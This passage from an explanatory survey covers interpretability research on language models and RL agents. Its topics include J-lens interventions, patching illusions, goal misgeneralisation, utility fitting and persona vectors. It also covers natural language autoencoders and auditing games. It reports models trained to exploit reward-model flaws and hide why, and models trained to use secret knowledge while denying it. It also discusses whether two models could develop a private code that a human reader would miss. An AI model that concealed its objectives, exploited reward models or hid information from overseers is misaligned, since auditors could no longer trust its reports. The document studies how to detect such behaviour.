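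| Model | Two-step questions: correct without a swap | Two-step questions: swap succeeds | Sixteen functions: swap succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48% | 29% | 38% |
| Huginn-0125 | 28% | 6% | 13% |

Qwen's results are close to Claude's, especially given that a swap can hardly redirect reasoning a model can't do. Removing the direction for the concept in the question left 72% of Qwen's previously correct answers intact, while removing the direction for an unrelated word changed none, so the effect depended on the concept. Removing ten directions at once left 64% intact, a much smaller loss than the near-total one in Claude, though the two ablations chose and removed the directions differently.

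A swap can fail even when the lens has found the right representation, as happened in Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. When the researchers swapped the concept only in the second pass, the swap succeeded in 21% of trials. In the failed trials, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of that pass, then fell to 44th while the original answer returned to first. Later passes had apparently recomputed the original concept from the prompt. When the researchers repeated the swap in every remaining pass, it succeeded in 38% of trials.

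Other results did not carry over. When researchers added a concept's J-lens vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked whether it detected an injected thought, it usually named the concept. Qwen and Huginn never did, and Ouro did for 31% of concepts. None of the three showed a concept in the lens when asked to think of something the prompt had not named. Wang and Reid suggest that the lens can't show content that isn't influencing the next token. That seems too broad, because the averaged Jacobian includes effects on later tokens and comes from other prompts. In their own experiments, instructing Qwen to focus on a named concept raised the concept's score in the lens from 0.07 to 0.38.

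*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the comparison to nine vision-language models. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the J-lens vectors formed early, middle and late groups of layers similar to those in Claude, but the groups were less distinct in some Gemma models. These similarities in how the vectors are arranged don't show whether the models use them to answer questions about pictures.

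### How a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention can change an answer for a reason other than the one researchers assume. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, give the example of a network with two modules, one storing who holds each object and the other storing where each person is. When the network is asked where the football is, the first module might send the holder's name to the second, which uses it to look up a place. Or the first module might somehow send the finished answer, which the second passes on. Cutting the connection between the modules ruins the answer in both cases. An ordinary patch often can't distinguish them either, because it may produce the same new answer in both.

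He and Wu therefore choose the two runs so that each account predicts a different answer. In the run they alter, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the run they copy from, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the copied message, the answer stays "room". If it passes on a finished answer, the answer is "kitchen". If it looks up Bill in its own records, the answer is "hospital". In a small language model (6.9 million parameters) built for the purpose, 97% of answers were the ones a lookup would give. The test also showed that, of two models that differed only in their training data, one passed on answers and the other looked them up. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary patch had given the same result for both.

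The spider swap has some of the same strength as evidence. The "ant" vector comes from an average over unrelated text, not from a run in which the model had already computed how many legs an ant has, so it probably didn't already contain the answer "6".

He and Wu also describe the opposite error, in which ablation fails to reveal a representation that the model uses but doesn't depend on. When they gave the modules a second route for exchanging information, ablating the first hardly affected the answers, although patching showed that the model was using it.

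A patch can also activate a pathway that normally does nothing, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 for a spider and −1 for an ant, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but a later layer would change the answer if it weren't. The model gets the animal from somewhere else. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from an ant run into a spider run. The strength along this direction goes from 1/√2 to −1/√2, which turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The second number is no longer 0, so the answer changes, and the researcher concludes that the diagonal represents the animal. Copying the whole activation would have given (−1, 0) and left the answer unchanged.

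In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The example still shows that a changed answer doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. The risk of wrongly concluding that it does is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the answer most. Gurnee and colleagues did not fit their J-lens vectors to the test questions, which reduces this risk. But the vectors reflect what later layers would respond to, which could include pathways the model rarely uses.

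Copying whole activations from real runs is a useful check because it can't create a combination like (0, −1) at the place where researchers copy them in. Gurnee and colleagues did this in Claude Opus 4.5 with the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and they found by patching that each value mattered at the depth where it had appeared.

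## How objectives and preferences form in training, and what can be read of them

When researchers read a fact from a trained system, such as which animal spins webs, they can check the reading because they know the right answer. The system may also represent what it is trying to achieve, but researchers usually have no correct answer to check that reading against. They know which behaviour they rewarded, but the system may have learned to pursue something else.

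### Why the reward does not settle the goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently.

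They call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one, so it earns little. The reward was correct, but in the training levels an agent pursuing the coin and one pursuing the right-hand end would have earned the same 10 points, so the reward did not favour either goal. The network learned whichever goal was easier to learn, which was apparently running right.

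Prediction error has the same limitation. Two language models that assign the same probabilities throughout the training text have the same loss, no matter how much their probabilities would differ on other text. ARC's translator and human simulator were a hypothetical example.

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But designers have to know which coincidence to remove from training, and it is sometimes less obvious than a coin always being next to a wall. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. After training where keys were scarce, the agent went out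 of its way when they were plentiful to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

An agent can often succeed without having learned the right goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but it may not have learned the right goal even partly, since an agent that only runs right will bump into many coins on the way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the standard agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

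Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of one agent had learned different goals. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin had no detectable effect on them. Anyone reading only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, and kept moving right, away from the place the critic rated highest.

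To define what it means for behaviour to look goal-directed, they compare two explanations of a path τ. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward R, and the other is that a device was following a fixed rule with no goal:

p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over all possible rewards R

The formula for devices is the same, but with rules in place of rewards. In a small grid world, one policy walked to where its goal used to be. This path was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere fitted the device explanation better. The test can therefore distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence, but nobody can compute the sum in larger environments. The test also describes only behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues emphasise that goal misgeneralisation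 can occur in a network that does not internally search for ways to reach a goal.

### A goal that researchers could move

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside another of these networks. It had 3.5 million parameters and had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

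The network's choice of route was partly predictable. In 5,000 mazes where the two routes split at some square, a formula using three distances correctly predicted 82.4% of the time whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, so being visibly close to the cheese seems to have made the network pursue it. The researchers concluded that the network had at least two goals and that the maze determined which one it followed.

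About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels had high values at the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in those eleven channels with activations from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the deciding square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The eleven channels therefore affected the network mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

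The researchers next raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 in that layer, to 5.5. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably this worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves along the path to the target:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of four move probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 is about 0.71. Averaged over all possible targets in 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. The edits were also less effective for targets farther from the route to the top right corner, because they moved one goal without removing the network's habit of going to that corner.

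### Reading and changing a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of its actions. This agent is a useful addition because Richens and colleagues tested their extraction only on agents that built an explicit model. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

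For every square on the board, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe chose among four directions and "never". It read only the 32 numbers that the agent computed for that square, so it had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, which suggests that the agent had worked out the moves itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

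The routes grew both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans matched its later actions more closely. In some levels, the agent seemed to drop a route that would not work and find a longer one. This is the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but it is weaker than the other evidence because it comes from individual examples.

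To test whether the agent acted on the plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and its direction for the required move at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In half the levels, this meant the agent taking a detour, and in the other half, it meant the agent pushing a box the long way round.

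| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random edits of similar size sometimes caused the detour too, so disruption alone may explain part of the effect, especially for boxes at layer 1. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route.

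To see when planning appeared, they also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it solved when made to wait before moving. The agent reliably benefited from this extra time only once its representations of future moves were fairly well formed. This correlation is what one would expect if the representations caused the improvement. It doesn't prove that they did, but the edits support the same conclusion.

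### Represented goals, dispositions and objectives

These experiments found three things that people might call a goal. A *represented goal* is a pattern in the activations that tracks something to reach, such as the position of the cheese. A *disposition to choose* is a regularity in behaviour, such as running right, and doesn't require the system to represent any destination. An *objective that drives planning* is whatever a system uses to compare the predicted results of possible actions.

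The CoinRun agent showed a disposition. The maze network represented a goal that influenced its route, but it may have moved towards the high activation in the channel without comparing alternatives. The Sokoban agent made plans that led to the targets, and Bush and colleagues decoded the moves but not the standard by which the agent preferred one plan to another. To find that standard, researchers would probably have to change it and check whether the agent then made plans suited to a new purpose, including in unfamiliar levels.

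### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Most research on what language models prefer starts from their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

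They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome o varies randomly around a mean μ(o) with variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and the variances are 0.36 and 0.64, the fraction is 0.8 and the model should choose x about 79% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the choices. If the fitted values also predict choices between pairs left out of the fit, the preferences are at least roughly consistent.

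This description fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a preference it might deny if asked directly.

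Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is some evidence that the models represent how desirable an outcome is. But words such as "devastation" already suggest that an outcome is bad, so the probes need the same comparison with word embeddings that Barenholtz made for pain and emotion. Decoding a utility also doesn't show that the model uses it.

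### How stable are the preferences?

Asking in both orders removes a bias towards the letter A from the average, but the model still has the bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preference for x adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing x, and that labelling either option A adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing that option. The model then chooses x 95% of the time when x is option A (log-odds of 3) and 27% of the time when x is option B (log-odds of −1). The average is 61%, correctly indicating a mild preference for x, but in any one conversation the letter affects the choice more than the preference does. If the model always chose A, the average would be 50%, and the model would look indifferent between the outcomes.

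Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities changed when they translated the questions, rephrased them, relabelled the options or put them after long passages of computer code. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated. More recent results also show that a single ranking predicts most choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models predicted on average 94.4% of choices between held-out pairs. The paper nevertheless argues that such preferences can fail to motivate the models.

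Other evidence is less favourable. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that models' rankings were often cyclic and changed when the researchers added or removed an irrelevant option. The models it tested are now old, and Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that scale reduces such cycles. But *Framing Matters* (2026) cites many studies in which models gave different answers to questions that were worded differently but had the same meaning, including questions about moral dilemmas.

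*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five wordings of each of its tasks and found that models' descriptions of their own values varied more with wording than their decisions in concrete scenarios did. The standard deviation between wordings was 9.3% of the average score on the values questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenario decisions.

A more fundamental objection is that no single ranking lies behind the choices. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. If it has one ranking, and the random noise has the same distribution for every option, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. A figure of 60% would break this rule even though there is no cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed.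 Assuming several rankings gave better predictions than assuming one.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of a fixed utility function. It is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' version, which gives each outcome its own variance. A high variance for z could weaken the model's preference for x over z even if the model had a single ranking. The dispute is partly about how much accuracy is enough, since a single ranking can predict over 90% of choices and still miss a regular pattern in the rest. Both descriptions are of dispositions to choose, which may not be objectives that the model plans to achieve.

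### Persona vectors

Training can also change a model's character, for example by making it more flattering. Persona vectors are an attempt to measure such traits in the activations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure uses the description to produce replies that show the trait and replies that don't. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two groups:

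v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Adding v to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting v suppresses it. To monitor the trait, researchers measure how far the activations lie along v. Suppose the average activations are (4, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, so that v is (3, 0). If further training moves a model's average activation on neutral questions from (1, 5) to (2.5, 5), the average has moved half the length of v towards the trait, perhaps before anyone has noticed a change in the model's replies.

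Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, reported that such shifts correlated strongly with changes in a model's traits after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). They could also flag risky training data in advance by checking whether its replies lay further along v than the model's own replies to the same prompts.

A persona vector includes any other difference between the two groups of replies, such as length or vocabulary. It also measures only traits that somebody has described. It can show that a model has become more flattering, but not whether the model is pursuing approval as an objective.

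### Training on reactions and changing beliefs

Training a model on a few hundred short replies can change more than the way it talks. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiment on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that people's core beliefs about themselves shape their immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events. If training on immediate thoughts gives a model the belief behind them, its answers about coping, what it notices and how it explains events should change too.

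The researchers used six beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, they fine-tuned ten open models on about 343 first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and the replies rarely named the belief. The researchers then gave the models new situations and compared the probabilities of six possible replies, one for each belief:

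score = (1 / number of tokens) × Σ log p(each token)

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long replies from scoring worse just because they are long. The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

On kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered, the models chose the trained belief 31–41% of the time, up from an average of 16.7%. The shift was toward the specific belief, not only toward its positive or negative tone. When a model chose a reply with the same tone as its training, the reply expressed the trained belief 46–52% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three beliefs of that tone. Training on the belief in being unlovable was an exception, because it raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable". Training on neutral replies did not have the same effect. Presenting the reactions as another person's thoughts, or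 as examples on a therapy worksheet, weakened the effect by at most half.

The change extended to factual questions. Models trained as incapable answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often than those trained as capable. Without that option, the two versions gave about the same number of correct answers, so the models trained as incapable still had the knowledge. But the training had made them less likely to use it. On questions that both versions could answer, they chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often.

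Wu and colleagues also estimated a direction for each belief from the trained models' activations. Adding that direction to a model without this training produced up to 30–60% of the training's effect, depending on the model. Part of the change therefore lies along a direction researchers can find and manipulate.

The researchers use "belief" for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. The effect shrank to 44–88% of its original size when the model played other roles. In one model, they subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral prompt, to remove any general preference for that reply. The shift then fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the effect in that model may therefore be a disposition towards certain kinds of reply, whatever the situation.

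### What post-training adds to the J-space

Post-training also teaches a model a character, the assistant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, uses the J-lens to compare a model before and after this stage. Both versions received a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and said "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens showed "safe" in the post-trained model if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. In the base model, the version before post-training, it showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

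The assistant's assessment of the dose thus appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. The same happened in nine prompts that mentioned a recent death in passing. Both versions expressed sympathy in their replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" were more prominent in the post-trained model while it read the user's message. Unlike a base model, an assistant doesn't have to predict what the user will write next, which may leave room at those positions for preparing the reply.

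The post-trained model also seemed to monitor its own behaviour. When it played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the J-lens at the start of its turn. When the researchers told it not to think about something while copying a sentence, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% in the base model. They treat this as tentative evidence of self-monitoring, because they didn't show that the failure, rather than the instruction alone, produced those words.

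The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply for it by selecting the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. When the reply instead began with a factual error, or with a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, the model argued for the error in only 3% of cases. The model seems to have represented the conflict with its preference, but this rarely changed what it wrote.

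These comparisons cover one point before post-training and one after it, so they don't show how the change developed. Wang and colleagues studied earlier training and found that the loss became sensitive to directions for grammatical agreement before the largest improvement in the models' grammar. They didn't test whether preferences develop in the same order.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether putting concepts into the J-space can change behaviour. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it only on its answers. Its behaviour then improved on uninterrupted tasks, although the training had included no examples of the better behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-lens during those tasks, and removing their directions largely reversed the improvement. Unlike in the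 "BUT" experiment, the model's behaviour depended on the concepts the J-lens showed.

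## Tests in which researchers planted the answer

Researchers can test a method for reading a model's objective by training a model to have a particular objective, habit or secret. They then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. This is the strongest test of a reading method so far, because the researchers know what they planted and can check the investigators' answer. The investigators also have to work out what to look for, which someone training a probe for flattery, for example, has already decided.

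A correct answer doesn't by itself show that reading the activations helped, since investigators could also have found it by talking to the model or searching its training data. A better test of a tool is to compare investigators who have it with equally capable ones who don't.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction dᵢ of length one. The autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for every feature, which is zero or more, and rebuilds the activation as

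ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant. In the standard version, training adjusts the directions, the constant and the way the strengths are computed to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, b is zero, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be written as three units of the first feature plus four of the second, or as five units of the third alone. Both reconstruct it exactly, but with λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes strengths slightly too small, so the best strength for the third feature is 4.95 rather than 5, which gives a loss of 0.4975.

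Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts where it is strongest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions a feature for chocolate in recipes. Barez and colleagues write that the method builds on decades of research on sparse coding. The problems they list include features that never become active and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random numbers.

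Sparse autoencoders did badly against simple probes on practical tasks in two 2025 studies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared classifiers built on feature strengths with classifiers built directly on the activations, including when examples were few or labels were wrong. The feature-based classifiers sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not reliably improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, while classifiers built on features did clearly worse.

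These results are a good reason to use a probe when the concept is known and labelled examples exist. Kenny Peng and colleagues, among others, still argue that sparse autoencoders can help people discover concepts nobody has thought to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that such simple calculations presumably have less capacity to invent information than a language model that describes activations. Tests with planted answers are a fair way to judge the claim about discovery, because the investigators start without a label.

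### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

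loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor is trained in the usual way to reduce its errors. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Plain copies of the model also trained badly, because the verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would probably be using at that point to predict the next words. Then they trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while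 the reconstruction kept improving.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is R² for whole activations. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone typically gave 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8. A few hundred words of text can thus preserve most of the variation in an activation. The missing 20–40% may still matter, because a small share of the variance can have a large effect on answers, as the J-space did.

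The two models might also have developed a private code, in which the wording carried information that a human reader would miss. To check, the researchers shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so there was little sign of such a code.

Much of the readable information may come from the warm start. On one test, a grader answered classification questions using only the descriptions, and reinforcement learning raised the score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83% to 86%. Scores improved on the other tests too, but a grader with the original text would probably do well on all of them. These tests therefore show that the descriptions contain information about the text, but not that they reveal how the model processes it.

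Editing a description gives better evidence. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead of a rabbit, a habit and carrots. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector:

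Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

When the researchers added enough of this vector at the line break, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit". The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Some of the other lines were barely coherent. The plan might be spread over several positions or matter more at another layer.

The edited text in the rhyme experiment contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, even though the edit didn't specify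 a number. This suggests the descriptions had captured something the model used to choose. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How to discount a description

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are specific but false claims. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved.

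Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the passage. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and try to confirm them by another method.

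These rules come from claims about the input text, because nobody could check any other kind. A description might include both a claim that the passage concerns Korea and a claim that the model suspects a trick. We know roughly how far to trust the first claim, but not whether the same rules apply to the second. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that false claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify. This matters because Anthropic already uses NLAs to check models before release.

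### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models on about a million examples. Some asked about hidden instructions that the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word, scaled to the same length:

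new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

An auditor can then ask for the information they want instead of reading through a general description. But the oracle can also guess from the question. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrongly and rarely expressed uncertainty. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording the question could change an oracle's score by 10%.

An oracle can also answer well by working out roughly what the input text said and answering from that, as a person with the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, gave them only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. Accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% in open models,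 and reached 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. The answers were not in the text, so the oracles must have obtained some other information from the activations, though not very reliably.

### The 2025 auditing game

During post-training, developers often score a language model's replies with a reward model, a network that predicts what people will prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and language models can learn to exploit those mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted the objective of doing so in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences of all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others harmful, such as an aversion to recommending that people see a doctor. Further training taught the model to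 act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The model also exploited listed preferences that the further training had left out, so it seems to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models in addition to the 47 habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The game showed that an audit with access to weights and training data can succeed, but it didn't show that reading activations was necessary, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

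Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and the success rate rose to 42% when another system combined the findings of many agents. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

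Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with sparse autoencoders when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, but failed when it didn't. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for the training data, since an agent could find the documents by looking up the texts in which a suspicious feature was strongest. That would be useful in an audit, but it differs from reading an objective in the activations.

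### Auditing without the training data

To separate the two, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. They gave these tools to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, an agent had to establish that the model under study knew its odd behaviour exploited recognised flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

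In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the reply. Some of the descriptions called the chocolate an example of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

When agents could search the training data, the results were less favourable to the NLA. It raised the success rate of agents that had all of the data, but it did not help agents that had only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents. Those agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Agents with all of the data did worse because they mainly searched the later training data, where they expected to find the cause.

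The NLA also may not have found the objective in the activations. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the invented study. It could have detected chocolate in the activation and supplied the connection to reward models from those weights. However, an NLA trained at a later layer, whose weights presumably contained the same information, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. This difference suggests that the earlier activations did contain the general idea.

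The grading may have favoured the tools that read activations. The researchers judged that an older set of rules gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to count it. This probably doesn't explain the NLA's advantage, because they settled the new rules before grading all the runs, and the clause could have helped the sparse autoencoder too.

A success rate of 12–15% is low for an audit. Running more agents helps only if someone can recognise the right report, and a real auditor would have no answer key. With a 13% chance of success per run, ten independent runs would produce at least one correct report about 75% of the time, but on average about nine of the ten reports would be wrong.

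### Models trained to keep a secret

Scoring is simpler when the secret is a single fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second followed an instruction written in the prompt in Base64, a code made of letters and digits. The third gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing it.

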